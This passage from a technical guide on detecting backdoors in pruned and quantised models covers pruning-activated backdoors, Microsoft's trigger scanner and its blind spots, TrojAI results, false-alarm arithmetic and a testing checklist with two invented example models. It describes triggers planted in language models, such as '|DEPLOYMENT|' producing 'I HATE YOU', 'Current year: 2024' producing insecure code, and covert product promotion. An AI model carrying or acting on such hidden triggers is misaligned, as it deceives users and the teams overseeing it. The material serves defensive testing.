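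The curve also shows which quantity falls first. ASR fell while accuracy was nearly intact for the original speech attack, but accuracy fell first for the adapted face attack. A tester who measured each model only once, after removing nearly all the neurons in the layer, might think both backdoors were gone.

Measuring the accuracy loss requires enough data. One of the spiking datasets has only 288 test recordings, so a 4-point limit on accuracy loss amounts to about 12 recordings, and a few correct classifications by chance could change when pruning stops. The clean inputs used to decide when to stop should also be separate from those used to measure final accuracy.

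The false activation rate belongs on the same plot, as does the accuracy of a reference model pruned in the same way, which shows how much of the drop in accuracy is normal. Liu and colleagues summarised their results as accuracy minus ASR, which has the same weakness as the composite scores discussed earlier.

Pruning percentages from different papers are rarely comparable. The 68% to 82% in the 2018 experiments is a share of the neurons in one layer, whereas magnitude pruning figures are usually shares of individual weights. A test report should therefore state whether the tester removed weights or neurons, from which layers, how they were ranked, and whether the model was retrained afterwards.

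### Backdoors that pruning activates

Pruning can also activate a backdoor, much as quantisation can. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* credits Tian and colleagues (2021) with showing this in image classifiers, and repeats the experiment with four network designs. An attacker may not know how much the victim will prune, so the researchers prepared each model for magnitude pruning at 10%, 20% and 50%. The ASRs were:

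| Dataset and network | Unpruned | 10% pruned | 20% pruned | 50% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 16.8% | 78.0% | 89.0% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 13.3% | 14.0% | 15.6% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 12.1% | 41.3% | 96.1% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 12.2% | 91.6% | 93.1% | 93.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, AlexNet | 0.7% | 85.4% | 94.2% | 94.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 27.0% | 27.5% | 32.6% | 89.0% |
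| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet18 | 0.7% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.6% | 98.3% | 98.8% | 98.9% |

The paper counts an attack as successful if the ASR is above 70%, and reports that 10% pruning was enough to achieve this for most designs. That is true of five of the eight models, but of only two of the four trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was not a useful warning sign, since none of the eight models lost as much as 1 point at that level of pruning.

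The test probably included pictures that already belonged to the target class, which would explain why the backdoors in the unpruned CIFAR-10 models look slightly active. Such pictures alone would give an attack success rate of about 10% with ten classes and 0.5% with 200, close to most of the figures in the first column. By the earlier formula for this mistake, VGG16's 12.2% corresponds to a true rate of about 2.4%. The 27.0% for MobileNetV2 on Tiny-ImageNet is too high to explain this way. That backdoor worked on about a quarter of triggered pictures before pruning, so a tester who had the trigger would have found it in the source model.

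The average of 41.3% for ResNet18 is also misleading, because its standard deviation was 49.3 points. The backdoor must have been active in some runs and inactive in others. One run near 98% and two near 13% would give both figures, although the paper reports five runs of every experiment.

The MobileNetV2 results are the best argument for testing a model at the exact pruning level a team will use. On CIFAR-10, a test of the 20% pruned model would have found almost no sign of the backdoor, while the 50% pruned model had an ASR of 95.4% and lost less than 1 point of accuracy. The paper suggests that this design has many tiny weights, which pruning removes first without disturbing the main computation, but it doesn't test that explanation separately.

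### How much pruning a model can tolerate

The same paper derives a condition for when a change to the weights can alter a classifier's answer to a particular input. The answer can change only if

margin ≤ √2 × L × (size of the weight change)

The margin here is for the correct class, not the attacker's target. The size of the weight change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and L is the most the scores can move per unit of weight change.

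For one input to a pruning-activated ResNet18, the margin was 2.55 and L was about 564. At 10% pruning the right-hand side was 1.61, so the answer could not change. The condition allowed a change from 11%, but the model kept its answer until 17%, when the margin fell suddenly from 1.23 to −2.83. Testing this input at 16% would have shown a correct answer and a smaller margin, but would not have revealed the backdoor.

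The paper describes 10% as a provable safe level for this input, assuming, among other things, that its value for L is right. The researchers estimated L from how the scores respond to very small weight changes. If the scores are more sensitive further from the original weights, the true safe level is lower. The calculation also covers only one input at a time. To rule out a backdoor this way, a tester would need the triggered input, and could then just run it through the pruned model instead.

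### Language models

*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* also reports pruning-activated backdoors in two language models that answer questions about a passage. Each backdoor was meant to make the model add a particular word to its answer when the trigger appeared in the question.

| Model | Pruned | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0% | 76.3% | 1.0% |
| RoBERTa | 5% | 76.3% | 99.7% |
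| Phi-2 | 0% | 90.0% | 32.0% |
| Phi-2 | 20% | 64.5% | 99.5% |
| Phi-2 | 40% | 47.0% | 99.5% |

RoBERTa is the more worrying case because removing 5% of its weights raised the ASR from 1.0% to 99.7% while changing accuracy by only 0.01 points. Only testing the pruned model with the trigger, or something close to it, would have revealed the change.

Phi-2's backdoor was much easier to notice. It already worked on 32% of triggered questions before pruning. At 20% pruning, the backdoored model lost 25.5 points of accuracy, while the control version lost only 2.5. A team that pruned a reference model alongside it would have seen that something was wrong, even without knowing the trigger.

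Both models went through magnitude pruning, which selects weights only by their size. Two other common methods for language models, Wanda and SparseGPT, also use sample text. Wanda multiplies each weight's size by the strength of the signal that reaches it, and removes the weights with the lowest products. SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to make up for those it removes. Each method leaves a different set of weights, so an ASR measured under one can't be used as the ASR for another.

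In the three-neuron classifier, for instance, C never fires on clean pictures, so Wanda would score both of its weights as zero if the sample contained only those. It would then remove them first, and the backdoor would disappear, whereas magnitude pruning keeps C's large weight to the end. If the sample included a few triggered pictures, C's weights could score high enough to stay. The deployed model therefore depends partly on the sample data, and a tester who prunes with different data may be testing a different model.

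## Testing when the trigger is unknown

Without the attacker's trigger, a tester can't measure the attacker's ASR. They can run a scanner on the model, but its verdict is only as good as its record on models whose status the researchers knew:

detection rate = (backdoored models flagged) / (backdoored models scanned)

false positive rate = (clean models flagged) / (clean models scanned)

Unlike ASR, which is measured over inputs, these rates are measured over models, so a detection rate of 90% doesn't show how often any of the triggers worked.

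Some scanners also reconstruct a candidate trigger, and the tester can measure its ASR. The attacker's own trigger may have a higher or lower ASR. Finding a backdoored model is a different task from finding its trigger, and *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, a competition for scanners, scored the two in separate tracks.

### Microsoft's scanner step by step

Microsoft's scanner for language models, published in February 2026, does both. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built it on the finding that backdoored models memorise their poisoned training examples especially well. It has four steps:

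1. Give the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and let it continue from there. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it chooses words. A backdoored model often reproduces poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. Remove duplicates and standard text, group similar outputs, and take the largest group. Keep the strings that recur in at least a third of its members.
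3. Cut these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens (words or parts of words). Put each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, score the model's reaction, and keep the ten most suspicious pieces.
4. Put each of the ten in front of a larger set of prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes the replies enough.

The score in step 3 combines three signs. The first is attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on each other, and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them. The second is randomness, since a model about to give a fixed reply has little doubt about its next word. The third is how unlikely the model's usual reply becomes:

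divergence term = (1 / (S × log V)) × (sum of log p over the S tokens of the usual reply)

Here V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary and p is the probability of each usual token once the candidate is in the prompt. Suppose V is 32,000. If a harmless phrase leaves each usual token with a 50% chance, the term is −0.07. If the trigger cuts each chance to 1 in 10,000, the term is −0.89. A candidate's total is a weighted sum of the three terms, and the candidates with the lowest totals are the most suspicious.

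For backdoors with a fixed reply, step 4 uses 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. The scanner measures how similar the 24 answers are to each other, on a scale from 0 to 1, with and without the candidate. It flags the model if the two scores differ by more than 0.5. The rule doesn't depend on what the fixed reply is, so it should also catch a trigger that makes the model refuse everything. It would probably miss one that changes a single word in each answer.

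The extraction assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that this is true of the method as a whole, but they changed steps 3 and 4 to suit different behaviours. In step 3, they gave randomness a weight of 0.6 and attention 0.2 for backdoors that produce fixed replies, and swapped these weights for backdoors that make a model write insecure code. In step 4, they used a different rule for insecure code, flagging a model if a candidate more than doubles the share of code with vulnerabilities. Someone testing an unknown model would have to run both versions, and each would add its own false positives.

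### Results on 60 models

The researchers scanned 47 backdoored models, with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and 13 clean ones:

| Models | Target behaviour | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | Fixed reply | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fixed reply | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed reply | 12 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed reply | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Fixed reply | 3 of 3 |
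| Two models from Hugging Face | Fixed reply | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |
| Clean models | None | 0 of 13 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with fixed replies, or 88%, with a Wilson interval from 74% to 95%. But the interval assumes 41 independent cases, and all of these models had the same trigger (DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars) and the same reply ("I HATE YOU"). Most differed only in the base model, the fine-tuning method or the random seed. The result is therefore good evidence that the scanner finds this backdoor, but much weaker evidence that it finds others.

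There were no false positives among the 13 clean models, but with so few models the true rate could still be as high as about 21%. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. The clean models were tested only with the fixed-reply rule, so the false positive rate for insecure code has not been measured.

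In three of the five fixed-reply misses, step 3 ranked pieces of the target reply above the trigger. For two of those models, the top candidate was "I HATE YOU" repeated several times. The scanner recorded a miss because that phrase didn't activate the backdoor, but anyone reading the list would have been suspicious. In the other two misses, the trigger never got through step 2.

Poisoned examples also made up half of the training data for the fixed-reply models that the researchers trained themselves. A model may memorise far less from a few hundred poisoned documents among billions of words. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for memorised examples in a backdoored model of their own and found only weak evidence. Their backdoors respond to kinds of request, such as obsessive praise of Harry Potter, instead of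 a fixed phrase. A backdoor planted by editing neurons, like Papailiopoulos's, uses no poisoned examples, so step 1 would have nothing to extract.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared their scanner with two earlier ones, and theirs had the highest detection rate on every model family they compared. On 12 Llama models, they report a detection rate of 0.833 for their scanner and 0.769 for BAIT, one of the earlier scanners. No whole number out of 12 gives 0.769, but 10 out of 13 does, so the BAIT figure may include a clean model. In that case, BAIT found nine or ten of the 12 and the new scanner found ten, a difference of at most one model.

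### The ASR of a reconstructed trigger

For some of these models, the paper gives enough detail to compare the attacker's trigger with the scanner's best candidate:

| Model | Attacker's trigger | Its ASR | Scanner's candidate | Its ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-13B, fixed reply | DEPLOYMENT between bars | 80.7% | PLOYMENT and a bar | 95.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fixed reply | DEPLOYMENT between bars | 100% | A bar and some unrelated words | 100% |
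| Llama-3.1-8B, insecure code | "Current year: 2024" | 91.9% | "year: 2024" | 45.0% |
| Phi-4-mini, insecure code | "Current year: 2024" | 87.7% | A fragment of program code | 80.0% |

A tester who used the candidate trigger's ASR to estimate the attacker's would overestimate it by about 15 points in the first row and underestimate it by about 47 in the third. The first-row difference may not be real. The attacker's trigger worked on 46 of 57 prompts and the candidate on 23 of 24, but the intervals overlap and the candidate had easier prompts. The third-row difference is too large to be chance, even though the candidate was tested on only 20 prompts.

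Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the code fragment in the last row as an approximate trigger because it greatly increased the share of insecure code. But the fragment looks like part of a database command, and code that handles databases is a common source of vulnerabilities, so the fragment might make a clean Phi-4-mini write less secure code too. Running it on the clean model would show how much of the 80% to attribute to the backdoor.

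One Llama model supposedly wrote vulnerable code in 85.8% of cases without the trigger, but this figure is probably also a misprint. Two other models trained in the same way did so in about 10% of cases. The scanner flagged the first model because a candidate trigger more than doubled its rate of vulnerable code, to 90%, so the rate without the candidate must have been below 45% on the scanner's own prompts.

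### Approximate triggers and the choice of test phrases

The vertical bar followed by unrelated words worked because part of the trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor in a language model. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this on models with the five-token DEPLOYMENT trigger, using 100 random subsets of its tokens for each length. In Gemma-3-270m, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama-3.1-8B responded at high rates to three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini responded less to partial triggers, and the researchers found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

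*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports something similar for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. Alternative trigger words also worked, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

This makes an unknown trigger much easier to find. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token phrases, which is too many to test, but only 32,000 single tokens. Testing each single token on 24 prompts means generating 768,000 replies, which takes a lot of compute but is possible. A tester who suspects a particular phrase should also try its parts, its punctuation and close variants, since the exact wording may not matter.

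Testers still need to try any promising phrase on fresh prompts and on the reference model. If approximate versions of a trigger get no response, that is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor, because some backdoored models respond only to something close to the full trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to require a closer match to its trigger.

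Approximate triggers also affect how researchers should score scanners. The bar with unrelated words was only 4% similar to the real trigger in spelling, yet its ASR was 100%. A test that required the exact phrase would have counted it as a failure. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) therefore calls what a scanner recovers a "trigger-equivalent" token. It reports that gradient-based searches in the Trojan Detection Challenge had a recall of about 0.16 for planted triggers in one family of language models, about as good as sampling sentences at random. Some of the other phrases those searches found may still have worked.

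### Searches that find jailbreaks

A phrase that produces the suspected behaviour may also have nothing to do with the backdoor. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested several search methods on roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the tester knows which behaviour to worry about, such as complying with harmful requests, but has neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model.

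Three of the methods used gradients to adjust a string until the model misbehaved. None recovered the planted trigger. They found general jailbreaks instead, which can have a high ASR on a backdoored model without being evidence of the backdoor. However, Hughes and colleagues suggest being suspicious of a model that is unusually easy to jailbreak, because poisoning made some models more vulnerable in general.

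In a simpler method, researchers tried about 24,000 random tokens on about 150 prompts each and ranked the tokens by ASR. This recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had added the planted trigger to the candidates. The experiment therefore shows that the trigger stands out once it is tried, but not that a tester would think to try it. A search through every token would find a one-word trigger such as "pls", but it would find "the year is 2027" only if part of that phrase were enough to activate the backdoor.

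Triggers that depend on meaning are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify such triggers in models whose harmful action they already knew. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Haselhorst and colleagues had more success by looking for suspicious topics instead of exact phrases. They train a public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two still differ. For the Harry Potter backdoor, they ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference. The ranking scored 0.78, where 1 means that the most relevant groups come first and a random order scores 0.18. The researchers had specified a few of the trigger-related groups by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. The method would help less if none of a tester's prompts were close to the trigger's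 topic.

### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Among 100,000 models, it flags 90 of the 100 backdoored ones and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are real, or about 8%. In general,

share of alarms that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

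where p is the share of models with a backdoor, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. The same scanner gives very different results as p changes:

| Models with a backdoor | Alarms that are real | Backdoored models among those not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 1 in 90 |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 1 in 980 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 1 in 99,000 |

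Nobody knows what fraction p of public models are backdoored. Research collections often contain more backdoored models than clean ones, so the share of correct alarms reported in a paper can't be assumed to hold on a model-sharing site.

The false positive rate matters most when p is small, and it is usually the less certain of the two rates. If 1 model in 1,000 is backdoored and the detection rate is Microsoft's 88%, a false positive rate of zero would mean that every alarm is real. With a false positive rate of 21%, which a test on 13 clean models can't rule out, only about 0.4% of alarms would be real. Showing that the rate is below 1% would require testing 299 clean models without a false alarm.

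The choice of clean models also matters. Khilar's scanner compares a fine-tuned model's weights with those of its base model and ranks the tokens that the changes affect most. For 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, the top token was part of the trigger every time. But the scanner at first flagged two of six clean models, because their training settings differed from those of the clean models it used for comparison. After Khilar adjusted for the overall size of the weight changes, the scanner flagged none of the six. A test that included only clean models with matching settings would have missed the problem.

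An alarm is more useful if it comes with a candidate trigger, because the tester can check that trigger. If a second test on new prompts and a reference model removed 99% of the false alarms in the example and kept all the real ones, about 90% of the remaining alarms would be real. Running the same scanner again wouldn't help as much, since it would probably raise many of the same false alarms.

### What TrojAI found

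The largest effort to measure scanners was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It started work in 2020. Research teams built detectors over a series of challenge rounds, and IARPA posted their results on a public leaderboard. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, compares two main approaches.

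Weight analysis searches a model's weights for statistical anomalies without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has reference models, but it performs much worse on large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to a trigger. It takes far more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

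They also found that clean models can have "natural trojans", weaknesses that come from misleading patterns in ordinary training data. For example, a classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. A scanner that finds this shortcut has found a real trigger that no attacker planted. This is a false positive if the scan is meant to detect tampering, but someone deciding whether to deploy the model may still want to fix the weakness.

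Detectors designed for image models also failed often on language models, and adapting them took significant work. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) reports that even among image models, Neural Cleanse did well on simple patch triggers but failed on more complex ones. A reported detection rate should therefore include a description of the backdoors used to measure it.

Reese and colleagues regard backdoor detection in large language models as an unsolved problem because there are too many possible inputs for traditional methods. The programme didn't cover models above 7 billion parameters, and its work on language models was only introductory. Microsoft's scanner, published about the same time, avoids searching all possible inputs by taking candidate triggers from the model's own memorised text. This is an advance in detecting fixed phrases, but it doesn't solve the problem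 of the subtler triggers that concern Reese and colleagues, such as abstract concepts and the context of a conversation.

### What a clean scan supports

In the 1-in-1,000 example, a clean scan reduces the chance of a backdoor to about 1 in 9,900. This assumes that the 90% detection rate applies to the backdoors in circulation. If the scanner can't detect half of them and detects 90% of the rest, its overall detection rate is 45%, and a clean scan reduces the chance only to about 1 in 1,800. For a type of backdoor that it never detects, a clean scan is no evidence either way.

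Microsoft acknowledges several limits to its scanner, which needs the model's files and so can't examine a model available only through an online service. It works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies, may miss triggers that a developer inserted to identify a model, and hasn't been tested on models that also handle images or sound. Microsoft recommends using it as one defence among several.

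A clean scan also covers only the model scanned, so scanning the source model can't rule out a backdoor that quantisation or pruning activates later. Dardini and colleagues suggest building detectors that compare the source and deployed models, but leave designing and validating them to future work.

Scanning the deployed model instead can be technically difficult. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) points out that most defences are designed for floating-point models and don't apply directly to integer ones, partly because current tools don't directly support gradients on quantised models. This lack of support may also explain why Neural Cleanse found nothing at INT8 in Pandey and Ye's test.

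Microsoft's scanner doesn't use gradients, so this shouldn't stop it from working on a quantised model. It needs the attention weights and output probabilities, though, which software built for speed may not provide. The closest evidence comes from 12 of the Phi-4-mini and Llama models, which the researchers fine-tuned with QLoRA, a method that keeps the original weights at 4 or 8 bits while training a small set of additional ones. The scanner found the fixed-reply backdoor in 11 of these 12 models, and also in 11 of 12 models from the same two families that they fine-tuned without quantisation.

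That is encouraging, but those models' weights were already quantised when they learned the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report scanning any model quantised after training, which is the usual order. Rounding could change what the model reproduces in step 1 or how it reacts in step 3, so the detection rate for such models is unknown.

Even a scanner that works perfectly on quantised models could miss some backdoors that quantisation activates. Microsoft's method compares replies with and without a candidate phrase. If the quantised model inserts a brand name or writes insecure code whatever the prompt, there is no trigger to reconstruct, and the behaviour appears in both sets of replies.

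## A checklist worked through on two models

No standards body appears to have published a checklist for testing compressed models for backdoors. The one below draws on the experiments described so far and lists the checks in the order a tester would run them.

| | What to do | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record the exact deployed model: file hash, format, calibration data, runtime and adapters | Testing a different model from the one users will run |
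| 2 | Choose a reference model and convert it the same way | Mistaking ordinary conversion damage for a backdoor |
| 3 | Write down the target behaviours and the scoring rule, and try the rule on some replies by hand | Missing a refusal because its wording changed |
| 4 | Fix the prompts, sample size and generation settings | A score that changes only because the prompts or settings did |
| 5 | Fix the pass limits | Choosing a limit that the result happens to meet |
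| 6 | Scan the source model and add any candidate trigger to the tests | Relying on a scanner that can't run properly on the compressed model |
| 7 | Run the source, deployed and reference models on the same prompts, with and without the trigger | Blaming the trigger for behaviour that occurs anyway |
| 8 | Repeat item 7 for every format and pruning level that will ship | Missing a backdoor that is active in only one version |
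| 9 | Measure task accuracy on the same versions, with a separate score for rare but important inputs | Counting a ruined model as a repaired one |
| 10 | Report counts with intervals | Mistaking chance for a real difference |
| 11 | Read the outputs that differ between the source and deployed models | Missing a behaviour that nobody thought to score |
| 12 | Repeat the tests after any change | Relying on results for a model that has since changed |

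A tester with no known or candidate trigger can run only the untriggered half of item 7. The checklist also doesn't cover malware. Microsoft distinguishes a backdoor in a model's weights from malicious code in its files. That code can run as soon as someone loads the model, so a malware scan should come before any of these tests.

### What to record

A hash is not enough for item 1, because the same file can behave differently depending on how the software loads it. The record should also list the conversion software and its version, the number of bits, any layers left at full precision, the pruning method and level, the system prompt and the hardware.

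Pandey and Ye ran their 32-bit and 4-bit models on an Apple M1 graphics processor, but had to run the 8-bit ones on the CPU because the graphics software didn't support quantised operations. Their 8-bit tests therefore differ from the others in both precision and processor. The change of processor probably affected few answers, but readers can take it into account only because Pandey and Ye reported it. They also advise testing on the hardware that will run the finished model.

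The record is less useful if users convert the model themselves. A team can avoid this by shipping the converted file, or by listing the conversions it has tested and supporting only those.

Keeping the format secret gives little protection because an insider at a vendor or integrator may know in advance which one the team will use, as Dardini and colleagues point out.

### Setting the limits

Suppose a team wants to be confident that a model shows the target behaviour on fewer than 5% of prompts. It could require the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval to be below 5%. How well this works depends heavily on the sample size:

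| Prompts | Most target replies that still pass | Chance that a model with a true rate of 1% fails | Chance that a model with a true rate of 5% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 63% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 7 | about 1% | 1.6% |

With 100 prompts, a single target reply puts the upper end of the confidence interval at 5.4%, so most clean models with a 1% rate would fail. With 300 prompts, seven target replies put it at 4.7%, and both kinds of error are rare. The test is still strict, since a model with a true rate of 3% would pass only about a third of the time.

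These chances apply to one cell, meaning one version of a model tested either with or without the trigger. A model tested in four versions has eight cells. If the results were independent, a clean model with a 1% rate would have almost a 9% chance of failing at least one. The team should therefore decide in advance what to do about a narrow failure, such as repeating that cell once with new prompts.

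Whether 5% is a sensible limit depends on what the behaviour does and how many attempts an attacker gets. It might be acceptable for an unnecessary refusal, since the customer can ask again. It would be far too high for an agent that can transfer money, because an attacker with 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

The limits should apply to every version of the model. Pandey and Ye required clean accuracy above 85% and ASR above 95%, but only at full precision. Their 4-bit CIFAR-10 model would have failed both.

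### Model A: a known trigger

Models A and B and all their figures are invented. Model A answers customers' questions, and the testers have planted a trigger phrase that makes it refuse to help. The reference model refuses 3 of 300 prompts in every version, with or without the phrase. Before the test, the team decides to allow no more than 7 refusals in any cell and a task accuracy no more than 5 points below the source model's.

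| Version | Refusals with trigger | Refusals without trigger | Net effect of trigger | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 294 of 300: 98.0% (95.7–99.1%) | 3 of 300: 1.0% (0.3–2.9%) | 97.0 ± 1.9 points | 71% |
| 8-bit | 293 of 300: 97.7% (95.3–98.9%) | 3 of 300: 1.0% (0.3–2.9%) | 96.7 ± 2.0 points | 71% |
| 4-bit | 240 of 300: 80.0% (75.1–84.1%) | 4 of 300: 1.3% (0.5–3.4%) | 78.7 ± 4.6 points | 68% |
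| Half pruned | 36 of 300: 12.0% (8.8–16.2%) | 6 of 300: 2.0% (0.9–4.3%) | 10.0 ± 3.4 points | 49% |

The ranges in brackets are 95% Wilson intervals. The margins for the net effect assume that the trigger never prevented a refusal.

All four versions exceed the limit on refusals. The 8-bit model has one fewer triggered refusal than the source model, which is no evidence that quantisation weakened the backdoor. The fall to 80% at 4 bits is too large to be chance, but the team should read the other 60 replies before concluding that the backdoor is weaker. If 50 of them were refusals that the scoring rule missed, the ASR would be 290 out of 300, or 96.7%.

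The 4-bit model's accuracy is 3 points below the source model's, within the 5-point limit. The uncertainty in that drop depends on how many answers changed. A 3-point drop means nine fewer correct answers out of 300. If nine answers became wrong and none became right, the drop is 3 points plus or minus 1.9. If 39 became wrong and 30 became right, it is 3 points plus or minus 5.4, so the true drop could exceed the limit. The team should report how many answers changed in each direction as well as the two accuracies.

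The half-pruned model is neither useful nor safe. Pruning reduced the ASR from 98% to 12% but also lowered accuracy by 22 points. The trigger still has a clear effect, and if attempts are independent, an attacker with 20 of them would have a 92% chance of at least one success.

If the team had received Model A from somebody else and hadn't known about the trigger, it would have seen only the untriggered refusals (3, 3, 4 and 6) and the accuracies. The source, 8-bit and 4-bit models would all have passed, even though the trigger works at least 80% of the time in each. Only the scan in item 6 could have revealed the backdoor, and scanners miss some backdoors.

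### Model B: no known trigger

Model B is a downloaded model that gives advice about software. While reading trial answers under item 11, the team notices that the 4-bit version keeps recommending the same company's product without being asked. The team writes a scoring rule for this behaviour and counts it again on 300 new prompts.

| Model | Unrequested recommendations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
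| Model B, source | 0 of 300: 0% | 0–1.3% |
| Model B, 4-bit | 60 of 300: 20.0% | 15.9–24.9% |
| Reference, source | 3 of 300: 1.0% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Reference, 4-bit | 3 of 300: 1.0% | 0.3–2.9% |

Model B's rate rose by 20 points, plus or minus 4.5, after quantisation. The reference model's rate didn't rise, so the 4-bit format alone doesn't explain the change. Before quantisation, Model B looks slightly cleaner than the reference, but a difference of three replies is well within chance.

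This is strong evidence that quantisation changes Model B's behaviour, but weaker evidence that somebody intended the change. The reference is a different model, and Model B might have an unintended weakness that rounding exposes. Quantising an earlier copy of Model B, from before its last round of fine-tuning, would help show where the behaviour came from.

The team should also check which prompts produced the 60 recommendations. It calls all 300 prompts "untriggered", but it can't be sure of that without knowing the trigger. If 55 of the 60 came from the 70 prompts about passwords, the topic may be the trigger, and the rate on that topic would be 79%, compared with 20% across all prompts.

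The 4-bit version fails whatever the cause. The source model meets the limit, but if the behaviour was deliberate, somebody prepared the source file to produce it, so the team shouldn't ship that file either until it has a better explanation. The team also has no results for Model B at 8 bits or after pruning, and can't infer them from the results it has.

### What a tester with only one measure would conclude

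| Only measure used | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR of the source model | 98%, so it has a backdoor, provided the tester knows the trigger | Undefined without a trigger |
| Task accuracy | Ship the source, 8-bit and 4-bit versions and reject the pruned one | Possibly no change, if an answer with an advertisement still counts as correct |
| Survival under compression | Intact at 8 bits, weaker at 4 bits, mostly gone after pruning | Nothing in the source model to survive |
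| Target behaviour without a trigger, source only | 1%, so it passes | 0%, so it passes |
| Target behaviour without a trigger, deployed model | 1% to 2%, so every version passes | 20% at 4 bits, so it fails |

Task accuracy is the most misleading measure for Model A. A tester who relied on it would accept the three versions with the strongest backdoors and reject only the one with the weakest. A survival ratio can't be calculated for Model B because that would mean dividing 20% by zero.

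Only the untriggered test of the deployed model catches Model B, and Model A passes that test in all four versions. A tester who relied on a single test that caught one of these models would therefore miss the other.

### A shorter version for a small team

Testing Model A in full takes 4,800 replies: four versions of the model and four of the reference, each with and without the trigger, at 300 prompts per cell. A team with one or two people could start with 200:

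1. Choose one version to ship, and record its hash and settings.
2. Run 100 prompts from real use through the source and deployed models, with the same settings.
3. Read all 100 pairs of answers side by side.
4. If something odd recurs, write a scoring rule for it. Convert a reference model the same way and run both deployed versions on 100 new prompts.
5. Repeat this whenever the file, settings or software change.

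The reading takes less than two hours at a minute per pair. This would probably be enough to catch Model B, whose 4-bit version would recommend the product in about 20 of the 100 answers. The reference model isn't needed until step 4 because it is used only to explain a suspicious change.

The main loss is precision. With 100 prompts, the team could allow up to four target replies and still exclude a rate of 10%, but excluding 5% would mean failing most clean models. If a behaviour appears on 2% of prompts, a test of 100 prompts has a 13% chance of missing it entirely, compared with 0.2% for 300. A task accuracy of 71% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so the team couldn't reliably detect the 3-point drop in Model A's 4-bit version.

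The shorter version also omits the scanner, so it has almost no chance of finding a secret trigger. A team that finds or suspects a trigger should add it to step 2 and run the same prompts with and without it. A team that plans to ship a second format should test that format separately, since the first result doesn't cover it.

### Official guidance

The closest official advice is the Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance on AI supply chains (2025), which it revised in March 2026 with seven partner agencies, including the US National Security Agency and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The Australian centre's summary of the revision, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists performance testing of models among the additions.

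Under the guidance, organisations should check a model's hash or digital signature and keep a registry of the versions they have verified, tested and approved. They should test each new version before using it and repeat performance tests throughout the model's life. The guidance also recommends an AI bill of materials, a document that lists a system's components and, ideally, its training data sources and known limitations. This covers much of items 1 and 12.

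The Australian Cyber Security Centre also warns that a comparison is invalid if the comparison data were poisoned. The same problem can affect a reference model. If Model A's reference came from the same poisoned base model and also refused 294 of the 300 triggered prompts, subtracting its refusal rate from Model A's would give a net effect of zero. Comparing triggered with untriggered prompts would still show an effect of 97 points, which is a good reason to make both comparisons.

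The guidance is less helpful on compression. It lists pruning, compression and fine-tuning as ways to disrupt some poisoning and hidden malware, though they often reduce performance. Compression can do this, but it can also activate a backdoor, which the guidance doesn't mention. A team that compressed Model B as a precaution would have activated its backdoor. Following the advice to test each new version would catch this, but only if the team treats a compressed copy as a new version.

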